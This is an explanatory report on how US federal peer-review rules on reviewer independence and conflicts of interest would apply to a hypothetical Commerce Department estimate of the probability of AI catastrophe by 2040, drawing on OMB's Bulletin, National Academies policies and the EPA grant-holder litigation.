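# Independence and Conflicts of Interest Among Peer Reviewers of Federal AI Risk Estimates

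## What a federal AI catastrophe estimate is and what its peer review requires

Peer review is the critical reading of a draft by specialists who took no part in producing it. The *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), or the Bulletin, requires US federal agencies to arrange peer review before they release important scientific information. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' budgets and regulations, issued the Bulletin in December 2004, and the Federal Register printed it the following month.

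An AI catastrophe estimate is a probability, or range of probabilities, that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale within a given period. An agency would normally need outside experts to review such an estimate before publishing it as its own finding. Many experts on the subject work for AI developers or own shares in them. Others depend on grants from companies and foundations with a stake in the debate, or have already said publicly what they think the risk is.

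Federal policy distinguishes four concepts that people often lump together when they talk about "bias". Independence is a reviewer's separation from the draft and from the agency that produced it. A conflict of interest is an interest, usually financial, that the outcome of the review could affect and that could impair the reviewer's objectivity. A point of view is an opinion the reviewer already holds on the question, which is not in itself a conflict. Balance applies to the whole panel, which should represent the range of respected scientific views and the disciplines the work needs.

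### How an agency would arrive at a number

An estimate needs a defined event and a defined period, and current figures differ on both. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defined a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors borrowed the thresholds from laws on frontier AI. Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent. A 5 percent estimate would be alarming for Hubinger's event, though fairly mild for Casper's.

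Estimates that cover different periods need the same care. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 percent chance over ten years would correspond to about 14 percent over the fourteen years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2040 (1 − 0.9^1.4 ≈ 0.14). Few people who give such figures believe the yearly risk is constant, which makes conversion harder still.

A survey is the cheapest way to get an estimate. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts gave a median estimate of something like a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Scher was speaking as an advocate, and his organization expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to go catastrophically wrong. An agency would want the survey's exact question and response rate before relying on his spoken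 summary.

Expert elicitation is slower and more structured. Analysts define the event precisely enough that nobody could later dispute whether it had happened. They choose a group of experts, brief them on the evidence and on common errors in judging probabilities, and ask each for a low, a central and a high value. Then they combine the answers by a stated rule. The choice of rule can affect the result as much as the choice of experts. For example, if three experts answer 0.1, 1 and 20 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 7 percent and the geometric mean is about 1.3 percent.

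A scenario model breaks the catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. For example, made-up values of 50, 20 and 30 percent give an estimate of 3 percent, and doubling any one of them doubles the estimate. Insurers do related work when they price rare disasters. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) noted that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposed the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

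Some critics doubt that estimating the risk of AI catastrophe yields knowledge. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that one must examine the actual pathways to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that merely look precise. Its two writers disclaim special expertise in AI and draw on long experience with environmental forecasts. An agency could accept their whole argument and still publish an estimate. A competent peer reviewer would do much of what they ask for.

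### No published estimate, and an invented one

No federal agency appears to have published a numerical AI catastrophe estimate by December 2026. The nearest equivalent is a survey of officials' personal opinions. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance...* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that dozens of current and former officials put the risk of losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science council, but the announcement includes no commitment to estimate a probability.

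CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, is the most likely federal source of such an estimate, but it is poorly equipped to produce one. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU.*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The center has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

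No real estimate exists, so the test case here is hypothetical. In it, the Commerce Department drafts a document that puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 1 to 8 percent, a range its staff derived from expert elicitation. The department plans to use the estimate to support a rule on frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

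### When the Bulletin applies

Bolten (2004), in *Issuance of OMB's "Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review"*, told the heads of departments and agencies that the Bulletin applied to all of them. The Bulletin covers scientific information that an agency releases to the public as its official view. OMB's definition of scientific information includes analyses and assessments from the social sciences and engineering as well as the natural sciences, so a document about the behavior of AI systems and the companies that build them easily falls within it.

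The Bulletin does not cover opinions, provided the agency makes clear that it is presenting somebody's opinion and not its own findings. If the Commerce Department published the elicited answers, plainly labeled as the views of the people it asked, it could argue that the Bulletin did not apply. It could not make that argument if it adopted 1 to 8 percent as its own estimate and based a rule on it. Nor could it avoid the Bulletin by using an estimate from an outside study. OMB does not directly regulate studies that outsiders supply, but an agency that plans to disseminate one must follow the Bulletin if the dissemination is influential.

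Information is "influential" if the agency can reasonably determine that it has, or will have, a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private sector decisions. It can have that impact without a rule. OMB gave the example of a technology whose economic viability depends on how the government characterizes it. In 2019 OMB told agencies to tailor their own definitions of the term, as E&E News reported, so the Commerce Department's version would matter in borderline cases, but the invented draft clearly qualifies.

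Stricter rules apply to highly influential scientific assessments. OMB defines an assessment as an evaluation of a body of knowledge that often uses professional judgment to bridge gaps in the evidence, as expert elicitation does. An assessment is highly influential if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if it has significant interagency interest. The first official probability of an AI catastrophe would be both novel and controversial, so the Commerce Department could classify it as highly influential without estimating its economic impact.

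The agency or the head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that oversees regulation, makes the decision. Instead of following the stricter rules, an agency may rely on the main findings of a National Academy of Sciences report, ask the Academy to review the draft, or get OIRA's approval for a different procedure.

### What reviewers are asked to judge

The agency writes the charge, its instructions to the reviewers, before it selects them. OMB advises agencies to ask specific technical questions and also request a broad evaluation of the whole product. For the Commerce draft, a specific question might be whether the staff chose a defensible rule for combining the experts' answers, or whether the experts all understood "catastrophe" in the same way. Reviewers must receive enough information about the data, methods and assumptions to work out how the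 agency reached its main conclusions. For an elicitation, this should include each expert's answers, since a range of 1 to 8 percent could come from experts who broadly agree or from two sharply divided groups.

OMB particularly emphasizes uncertainty. Reviewers should ensure that the draft identifies its uncertainties and explains what they imply for its conclusions, and they can help by separating scientific facts from professional judgments. An agency may also ask them whether its judgments are reasonable. That question would matter most for an AI catastrophe estimate, because an elicited probability of an unprecedented event consists almost entirely of judgment.

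The charge should tell reviewers not to advise on policy, including how much uncertainty is acceptable or how much precaution to build into an analysis. OMB reasons that these choices belong to the government and that accountable officials must make the final decisions. Reviewers' expertise in machine learning doesn't give them special authority over how much risk the public should bear.

Sanger and Volz mention a case that illustrates the difference between estimating a risk and deciding whether to act on it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act on some threats even if they were remote, a position that became known as the one percent doctrine. Reviewers should judge whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 1 percent, while the Commerce Department, and ultimately Congress and the voters, should decide whether 1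 percent is enough to justify a rule on frontier developers. In practice, answers to one question influence answers to the other. A reviewer who thinks regulation would be a disaster can argue for a lower number on purely technical grounds, and one who fears extinction can argue for a higher one, which is one reason it matters who the reviewers are.

### What the public learns about the review

Each agency must post a list of its planned reviews and update it at least every six months. Each entry gives the document's subject, the timing of the review, the expected number of reviewers, the expertise required and whether the public may nominate reviewers. The public can comment on these plans. For a highly influential assessment, the agency should also, whenever feasible, release the draft for comment and hold a public meeting where outsiders can address the reviewers.

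Afterwards the agency publishes the charge, the reviewers' report and a written response explaining where it agrees or disagrees with the report and what it has done as a result. The report names the reviewers and gives their affiliations, with a short paragraph on each person's credentials and relevant experience, but it need not show who made which comment. OMB chose this as a compromise between candor and accountability.

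The disclosure rule is weaker for financial interests. When an agency decides that it needs a reviewer with a real or perceived conflict, OMB says only that the agency "should consider" disclosing the conflict publicly. A reader of the Commerce Department's report would learn that a reviewer works at a university but might never learn that she owns shares in an AI company or advises one for a fee. Agencies must report to OIRA each year any appointments they made under an exception to the independence or conflict standards, but this is a poor substitute for disclosing the conflict next to the reviewer's name.

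Courts can do little to make agencies comply with the Bulletin, because it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. But an agency that bases a regulation on the assessment must certify in the rule's record how it complied.

### Exemptions, and the secret testing framework

Agencies do not have to arrange peer review for certain information related to national security or foreign affairs if doing so would interfere with the need for secrecy or promptness. Because this exemption does not cover everything that touches on security, it would be unlikely to apply to a public document supporting a public rule, but it might apply to an estimate based on secret tests of AI models.

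Such tests exist under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order establishes a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Participating developers give the government access to any model that crosses the classified threshold for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside can catch errors.

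The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models by the beginning of August 2026 and had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or confirm who took part. If the Commerce Department's experts had drawn on those results, an outside reviewer without a security clearance could not check a central part of the evidence.

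OMB also exempts regulatory impact analyses, the studies of costs and benefits that agencies prepare for major rules, because other parts of the government already review them. The exemption does not cover the data and analytical models used in those analyses. The Commerce Department could not avoid peer review by moving its 1 to 8 percent estimate into the rule's impact analysis, because the elicitation that produced the range would still need peer review.

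Agencies may also skip review for health or safety information that they judge time-sensitive. A forecast that runs to 2040 is a poor fit for this exemption, although an official who thinks the danger is imminent might try to use it. Finally, the head of an agency can waive or postpone the requirements for a compelling reason, but OMB expected this to be rare.

### The 2025 order, and whether the Bulletin is still in force

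*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, Executive Order 14303 of May 2025, later added to these rules by listing nine properties that science in federal agencies should have. Two of them concern reviewers, requiring that science be "subject to unbiased peer review" and "without conflicts of interest". The order doesn't define either phrase.

The next month, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy supplied definitions that are milder than the slogans. For unbiased review, OSTP (2025) told agencies to prioritize expertise, independence and viewpoint diversity when choosing reviewers, and to clearly disclose potential conflicts. It also called for freedom from financial, personal or institutional influences that could bias the outcome. Its instructions mainly cover disclosing, mitigating and managing interests. They include a general call for strict policies but no list of ties that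 disqualify a person. OSTP wrote mostly with research grants and manuscripts in mind, so its guidance fits the review of an agency's own risk assessment only loosely. The American Institute of Physics' science policy news service reported that agencies' plans for carrying out the order generally build on what they already had.

A different clause of the order could cause the Commerce Department more trouble. Under that clause, agencies should rely on highly unlikely scenarios in their decisions only where the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. Opponents of the rule would cite the clause against an estimate whose lower end is 1 percent. The department would answer that a small chance of an enormous loss is pertinent to a rule meant to prevent that loss.

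There is no sign that OMB has withdrawn the Bulletin. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Office of Management and Budget's Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* describes it in the present tense. Agencies must still submit yearly summaries of the reviews they conduct under it, according to a federal page on the *Information Quality Act of 2000*, the statute on which the Bulletin is based. The 2025 order also leaves that statute in place and uses its procedures for correcting faulty information. A bill that would require OMB to update its wider information quality guidelines passed the House by 362 votes to 1 in February 2026 and went to a Senate committee, according to The Lobby News' *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*.

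### Where the experts work

The Commerce Department would then have to find reviewers. The available figures are rough, but they suggest that AI expertise and computing power are concentrated in the private sector. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wrote that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

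These numbers are second-hand, come from an opinion piece, and describe AI researchers in general. A count of AI doctorates in the private sector includes a new PhD who joins a bank's fraud team and has nothing to do with frontier models. It also leaves out economists, security analysts and specialists in judgment who study catastrophic risk. Nobody seems to have published a census of AI risk experts by employer.

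Leaving industry does not always end the dependence on it. Hatheway notes that academics often need corporate partnerships to get enough computing power for their work, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from the developers whose models it examines. The Federation of American Scientists points to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as a group with fewer conflicts of interest. Their contracts restrict outside work, and they depend on the government for funding rather than on developers, though that dependence is also a tie.

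The Commerce Department could easily shortlist an Anthropic engineer, a professor with a computing grant from Google and an analyst at a federal research center. It must settle each reviewer's legal status before it can say what they must disclose or whether they must step aside. Federal ethics law covers reviewers who are federal employees, including special government employees, whom an agency appoints for a limited number of days. For all other reviewers, the agency must adopt or adapt the National Academies policy on selecting committee members. The same shareholding can therefore be subject to different rules, depending on how the department engages the reviewer who owns it.

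## Independence from the agency and from the draft

The Bulletin uses "independence" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a reviewer is independent if she took no part in producing the draft. The broad sense also requires that she not depend on the agency sponsoring the review, because someone who works for an agency or relies on its contracts for income may hesitate to tell it that its work is poor. Neither sense concerns ties to industry. An Anthropic engineer who has never dealt with the Commerce Department is independent of it however many Anthropic shares he owns. The department would have to decide separately whether his shares create a conflict of interest.

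The Bulletin's narrow rule bars anyone who participated in developing a document from reviewing it, without exception. How strictly the broad rule applies depends on the document and the kind of tie the reviewer has.

### The agency's own scientists

An agency may let its own scientists review an influential document if they did not work on it and comply with federal ethics law, but it must exclude them from reviewing a highly influential scientific assessment. OMB cited the National Research Council's view that outside experts can be franker than insiders, "who may feel constrained by organizational concerns". The exclusion does not apply to special government employees whom the agency employs only to conduct the review, because otherwise the appointment itself would disqualify outside experts.

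The one exception covers only scientists from a different agency of the same department. Suppose CAISSI wrote the draft. Its own staff could not qualify, but the Commerce Department could seek a review from a statistician at the Census Bureau, which is also part of the department. She would need essential expertise that the department could not obtain elsewhere. She could hold no management or policy position and could have had no part in developing the draft or reviewing it earlier. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Commerce would have to approve the finding that she qualifies personally, in writing, before her appointment. Since a university statistician could probably do the same work, the department could seldom justify using the exception.

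The bar does not extend to other departments, so an Energy Department scientist could review the Commerce draft without a special finding. OMB acknowledged that people in other federal and state agencies may have indispensable expertise.

OMB also said that scientists from one institute of a large science agency, such as the National Institutes of Health, could review another institute's documents. It intended this for agencies without significant regulatory responsibilities, so a department planning a rule on frontier AI developers would have trouble justifying the same arrangement.

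### Grants, contracts and repeat service

Many outside experts receive federal money, and the Bulletin treats that money differently depending on how much control the agency has over the work. Competitive research grants generally raise no question of independence. OMB reasoned that the scientist proposes the hypothesis or method herself, which puts some distance between her and the agency, and that other scientists judge the proposals, which limits the agency's influence over her research.

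Contracts and consulting work lack both protections, because the agency decides what it wants and whom to pay. The Bulletin does not automatically disqualify contractors, but warns that significant contractual relationships may compromise independence, depending on the situation. Researchers are also less independent under a cooperative agreement than under a grant, because agency staff work with them to design or carry out the study.

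OMB's reassurance about grants concerned advice to the agency "on other projects". A scientist is in a different position if her grant paid for a survey that the Commerce Department then used as the basis for its estimate. Winning the grant competitively doesn't show that she can judge her own survey impartially.

Frequent service can also bring a reviewer too close to an agency. For highly influential assessments, agencies must avoid using the same reviewer repeatedly unless her participation is essential and they cannot find an equivalent elsewhere. They should also rotate the members of standing panels. These rules could constrain reviews of AI risk estimates. If the Commerce Department revised its estimate every year and appointed a fresh panel of eight each time, it would need 40 reviewers in five years. It would probably invoke the exception for essential expertise.

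### The dispute over the 2003 proposal

OMB's first version was much harder on scientists with agency money. For the most important regulatory information, OMB (2003) listed four factors that counted against a prospective reviewer:

- a financial interest in the matter
- recent advocacy of a position on it
- substantial funding that the reviewer was currently receiving or seeking from the agency, whether through a contract or a research grant
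- multiple recent reviews for the same agency, or an earlier review of the same matter

The third factor covered indirect funding, such as money that reached a scientist through her university. OMB argued that agencies often pay for the science behind their regulations and then oversee its review, so scientists might feel pressure to support what they thought was the agency's position. If an agency needed a reviewer who was or appeared to be biased, it also had to appoint one with "a contrary bias".

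Critics thought the proposal favored industry. Public Citizen (2003), a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that the list included money from the agency but not money from regulated companies. It cited a 2001 finding by Congress's audit office that two members of a panel reviewing the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) risk assessment of the chemical 1,3-butadiene owned stock in companies that made or distributed it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Proposed Changes to "Peer Review"* (2003) claimed that the proposal would bar most agency-funded scientists from serving but allow scientists employed or funded by industry, unless those scientists had a direct financial interest in the issue under review.

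"Prohibit" was too strong a word, since OMB had written that the proposal "does not flatly preclude" reviewers who raised such concerns about independence. But the proposal did treat university scientists differently depending on who funded their unrelated work. An agency grant fell squarely under the third factor, while a company grant gave a professor no obvious financial interest in the matter under review. Under the 2003 list, a Commerce Department grant would have counted against a computer scientist reviewing an AI risk estimate, but a Google grant might not have.

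The drug manufacturers' trade association also opposed the proposal, telling OMB that it would add time and expense for little value, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* recounts that the American Bar Association accepted agency funding as a relevant factor but considered private funding from an interested company, industry or citizen group equally important. Many of the 187 comments raised the concern that the criteria would exclude the most qualified people.

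In April 2004, OMB relented on grants, stating in its revised text that a research grant won through peer-reviewed competition did not disqualify a scientist from serving as a reviewer. It also dropped the rule about contrary bias. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had praised the first version, refused to support the revision, though its stated objections concerned agencies' discretion and the exemption for National Academies reviews. In the final text of December 2004, OMB kept the change on grants and told agencies to adopt or adapt the National Academies policy on conflicts. For information relevant to specific regulations, it also required agencies to examine a reviewer's financial ties to regulated businesses, other stakeholders and the agency itself.

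The bar on agency employees stayed in the final text. OMB Watch, a group that monitored the budget office, called this a "double standard" because experts associated with affected industries could still review the most important documents if they disclosed their affiliations. The final text requires more than disclosure, since the agency must apply some version of the National Academies policy to these experts. Even so, a CAISSI scientist with no financial stake cannot review CAISSI's estimate, while the department has some discretion over how to treat an engineer from OpenAI.

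### The EPA's ban on grant holders

The argument over grants resumed in October 2017, when EPA head Scott Pruitt issued a directive on the agency's 22 advisory committees, some of which review its scientific drafts. The directive required that no member "be currently in receipt of EPA grants" (quoted in Agri-Pulse, *New policy on EPA science panels excludes EPA grant recipients*, 2017). It covered principal investigators, co-investigators and anyone else who would benefit substantially and directly from a grant. It exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received EPA grants.

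Pruitt based his case on the amount of money involved. According to The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*, the agency calculated that members of three major panels had received about $77 million in direct grants over three years while serving. That total does not show how many members shared the money, how far any one of them depended on it, or whether the grants affected their advice.

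Former officials of the EPA and other federal agencies opposed the directive in court. They argued that EPA grants are very competitive and so tend to go to leaders in their fields (Harvard Law School, *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive*, 2020). The agency also directs its grants toward new environmental questions, so the recipients become the experts on them. An agency that excludes its grant holders may lose the people who know most about the problems it has just begun to study. Federal funding for research on AI risk could likewise make its recipients the experts. *Big win in court!* (Gottlieb, 2020), written for the lead plaintiff in one of the lawsuits, repeated the complaint from 2003 that the agency had placed no comparable limit on industry representatives.

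Federal district courts in Washington and Massachusetts at first concluded that they had no power to review the directive, according to Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, but a court in New York ruled against the EPA. On April 15, 2020, it struck down the ban on grant holders and refused to leave it in place while the agency sought a new justification. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* notes that the agency did not have to reopen the membership of any existing committee.

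Later that month the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the dismissal there. It found that government-wide regulations on advisory committees gave judges a standard to apply (Justia, *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, 2020) and that the EPA had failed to explain its change of policy. Federal ethics rules had long allowed grant holders to serve if they stayed out of matters that would specially affect their own grants (Midpage, 2020). Judge David Tatel wrote that the agency had also failed to consider how the ban affected its legal duties concerning science (E&E News, *D.C. Circuit hands down 'resounding win for science'*). Two other judges, one appointed by Ronald Reagan and the other by Bill Clinton, joined his opinion. The appeals court in Boston also revived the Massachusetts case, mainly on procedural grounds.

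These decisions rested on the EPA's poor explanation. They left open whether an agency may exclude its own grant holders, so a later administration could try again with better reasons. If the Commerce Department set up an advisory committee on AI risk and barred its grant holders from serving, it would have to explain why it departed from OMB's judgment that competitive grants are generally harmless.

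### A professor and a contractor

A National Science Foundation (NSF) grant does not tie a computer science professor to the sponsoring agency, because the foundation is not part of the Commerce Department and had no role in the draft. The grant would not have counted against her even under the 2003 proposal. If it came from the Commerce Department, the final text would still protect her, provided she had proposed the research and won the money in a peer-reviewed competition. She would lose that protection if the award were a cooperative agreement and CAISSI's staff had helped design her experiments.

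A researcher under contract to CAISSI is harder to classify, and the department should start by reading the contract. If he tested models for CAISSI and the drafters used his results, he helped develop the document and cannot review it, however small the contract. If he worked on something unrelated, the department has to judge how dependent he is on CAISSI. A one-off payment for a training course two years ago is trivial. A contract that supplies half his income and comes up for renewal the month after the review gives him an obvious reason to soften his criticism.

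It also matters which part of the department wrote the draft. OMB refers to contracts with "the agency or office sponsoring a peer review". If another Commerce office had written the estimate without CAISSI's help, the researcher's contract would be a weaker tie, though I would still expect the department to disclose it.

Frontier developers also have working relationships with CAISSI. OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with the center since the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. An OpenAI scientist who owns shares in the company and designs tests with CAISSI's staff has both an independence problem and a financial conflict, and selling her shares would resolve only the financial conflict.

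### The expert whose probability is in the draft

In the test case, the Commerce Department's staff derived their range of 1 to 8 percent from expert elicitation. OMB did not address whether one of those experts can review the result. The answer depends on what counts as participating in "development of the work product".

The case for letting her serve as a reviewer is that she only supplied data, while the staff chose the experts, wrote the questions, combined the answers and drew the conclusions. Scientists whose published papers appear in an agency's bibliography also supply evidence, and few people would read the Bulletin as excluding all of them from reviewing the agency's work.

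That comparison does not hold in a small elicitation. A cited author did her work for other purposes, usually before the agency began drafting, whereas an elicited expert gave her judgment at the agency's request for this document, which consists largely of such judgments. In many elicitations the experts also help refine the definition of the event, or revise their answers after discussing them, which makes their role even closer to that of an author.

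The charge would also have her deciding how much her own opinion should count. Take the three experts in the earlier example, who answered 0.1, 1 and 20 percent. Their arithmetic mean is about 7 percent, and the highest answer contributes 95 percent of it. If the staff discarded that answer as an outlier, the mean would fall to 0.55 percent. A reviewer who had given the 20 percent answer might still be fair when the panel discussed outliers or the choice of mean, but the department could hardly present her view as a second opinion.

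A mass survey is different. If 2,000 researchers answered and the department used the median, no single answer would noticeably affect the result, and respondents would have little reason to defend the survey. The department could reasonably treat them as sources of data and let them review the draft, provided it disclosed that they had taken part. Anyone who helped write the questionnaire would still be ineligible. The department would have to ask candidates whether they had responded, because a survey that promised anonymity may leave no usable list of respondents.

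Excluding experts who took part in the elicitation could remove much of the pool of qualified reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 people in the country know enough to judge the estimate. An elicitation with 20 of them would leave 40, probably without many of the best-known experts, since the staff would have approached those first. If the staff instead asked all 60 and 45 answered, a strict rule would leave only the 15 who declined. Some were presumably busy, but others may have declined because they think such probabilities are meaningless, so a panel drawn from the 15 would lean toward people who reject the exercise.

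The department can avoid most of this by planning the review before the elicitation. It could divide the 60 at the start, ask 20 for probabilities and hold back a comparable group as potential reviewers. Some of that second group could examine the definition of catastrophe, the list of experts and the rule for combining answers before anyone gives a number. OMB similarly recommends consulting peers before an agency invests time in a risk model. These reviewers should criticize the plan but leave the staff to rewrite it, because a reviewer who redrafts the questions becomes one of the authors.

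Some of the review work also requires no opinion about AI. OMB considers applied mathematics and statistics essential for reviewing models. A specialist who has run elicitations on nuclear safety could check whether the questions were clear and whether the combined range reflected the experts' disagreement. She could not judge whether the experts' beliefs about AI were sensible, so the panel would still need some of the AI experts the department had held back.

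The 20 elicited experts can still help without serving as reviewers. The staff can ask each expert to confirm that the draft reports her answers correctly, and all of the experts can submit public comments. An expert who believes the department misused her answer should say so publicly, and the reviewers should read what she writes.

### CAISSI's reporting line

The Bulletin's rules measure a reviewer's independence from the agency. They work best when the agency controls the draft and chooses the reviewers, and it is now less clear that CAISSI does both. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, cites two former officials, who asked for anonymity, as saying that the center reports informally to the White House. Critics told AP that the administration might politicize the center's findings, or mute them in deference to the technology industry.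 Others argued that a closer connection to President Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published the previous month, relays an account by the news website The Information. Citing unnamed officials, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. Cairncross was also among the officials who told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Hindustan Times. The evidence comes almost entirely from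 anonymous sources, but the separate accounts are consistent.

If Kratsios's office directed the people writing the estimate, a scientist on his staff would be a poor choice of reviewer. Yet the bar on agency employees would not literally apply to her, because the Commerce Department does not employ her. The department would have to rely on the Bulletin's general instruction to ensure that reviewers are independent of the sponsoring agency, and it would be sensible to treat the White House office as part of the sponsor. The professor with the NSF grant also seems slightly less independent, because the NSF, though a separate agency, answers to the same President.

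The direction of any pressure is hard to predict. Officials who want American companies to move fast might prefer a low estimate, while those who want security agencies to control AI might find a high one useful. Either group could get a sympathetic panel without breaking an independence rule. If 40 experts remained eligible and half of them thought the draft estimate was too high, the department could appoint six from that half, none of whom had any connection to the agency or the draft. The balance requirement should prevent this, but the department also decides what counts as balanced.

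In 2003, OMB acknowledged that an agency is sometimes the wrong body to arrange or oversee the review of its own work, and asked for comments on whether someone else should choose the reviewers. Public Citizen opposed giving the job to a central body, arguing that agencies needed flexibility and that centralization would not raise public confidence. The final Bulletin allows, but does not require, an agency to hire an outside organization to select reviewers and manage the process.

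OIRA, the office that oversees compliance with the Bulletin, is part of the Executive Office of the President, so its oversight would not help much if the pressure came from the White House. Readers of the finished estimate might not know they had reason to question the reviewers' independence, because the Commerce Department must publish the reviewers' names and affiliations, but the Bulletin does not require it to disclose who supervised the drafters.

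## Employment, shares and consulting income of outside reviewers

An engineer who has never dealt with the Commerce Department can still gain or lose money from a rule on frontier developers. If he reviews the draft without becoming a federal employee, the department must judge that financial interest under the National Academies policy or its own adaptation of it. The National Academies, a scholarly organization with a federal charter to advise the government, wrote the policy for the volunteer committees that do most of their work.

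### The 2021 definition

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) treats a person as having a conflict in any of three circumstances:

- She has a financial interest that the outcome of the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably".
- Her spouse, domestic partner or dependent child has such an interest.
- She has a current relationship, of a kind on the policy's list, with an organization that has such an interest.

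Financial interests include shares, bonds, patents, copyrights and stakes in businesses. The Academies ignore any asset worth less than $15,000, as well as diversified mutual funds and similar investments of any value. They set no minimum for income. A reviewer could therefore own $14,000 of Google shares without a conflict, but she would have one if she held a current $500 consulting contract with Google.

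The listed relationships include employment, business partnership, paid consulting or advising, expert witness work (even if unpaid), and service as an officer, director or trustee. Research funding also counts, except for unrestricted awards made on merit. Any of these relationships creates a conflict if the committee's work could affect the organization's finances. A Google engineer with no shares and a secure salary therefore has a conflict if the work could affect Google's finances.

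The family rules are less clear. A husband's $50,000 of OpenAI shares would disqualify his wife. His job at OpenAI is on a separate list of ties that she must disclose, which suggests that the job alone would not disqualify her. If OpenAI pays him partly in shares, though, those shares may soon disqualify her anyway. The definition of a conflict does not cover adult children. In the Academies' example, a committee member whose adult daughter is a vice president at a carmaker could serve on a study of fuel economy rules, but the Academies would disclose the daughter's job.

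Past ties do not disqualify anyone, but the Academies treat those that ended within the last five years as relevant relationships and disclose them when they form the committee and again in its report. They must also disclose unpaid advice to an affected company, whether current or past, and ties to any organization that has taken a public position on a central issue in the study. An employee of an advocacy group that wants AI development halted would have to disclose her job even if the group had no money at stake.

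### The 2003 version and the agencies' forms

OMB issued the Bulletin almost 17 years before the 2021 policy took effect, and the Bulletin's footnotes cite the National Academies' 2003 *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest*. The 2003 policy defines a conflict as "any financial or other interest" that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. Because the definition includes "other" interests, the president of a professional society that campaigns for a fixed position might have a conflict even if no money is involved.

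The 2003 policy also covers the interests of a person's employer, business partners and anyone else with whom she shares substantial finances. It counts a pending job application as a current interest, so a professor waiting to hear from Anthropic about a job would have a conflict. The 2021 list does not include job applications. The 2003 policy sets no dollar threshold, but Goozner and Maudlin (2006) reported in *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* that the accompanying form included a question about holdings above $10,000 in an affected company.

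The older version is weaker in other respects. It covers only current interests, excluding those that have expired and "cannot reasonably affect current behavior", and it does not require the Academies to publish past relationships. The Academies kept members' disclosure forms confidential, with narrow exceptions.

Agencies have based their own forms on this older text. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, says it has adapted the Academies' policy for outside reviewers. Its November 2021 form for reviews that support regulation (NOAA, 2021) repeats the 2003 wording about employers, business partners and shared finances, even though the new policy had taken effect two months earlier. Another NOAA form likewise limits conflicts to current interests.

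The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has its own form, the *Occupational Safety and Health Administration Conflict of Interest (COI) and Disclosure Form* (2023). The form's stated purpose is to ensure that invited experts "are not compromised", and OSHA expected 36 people to complete it. OSHA filed the form with a copy of OMB's Bulletin, whose footnotes refer to the 2003 policy. According to OSHA's list, the agency's approval to use the form ran until October 31, 2026.

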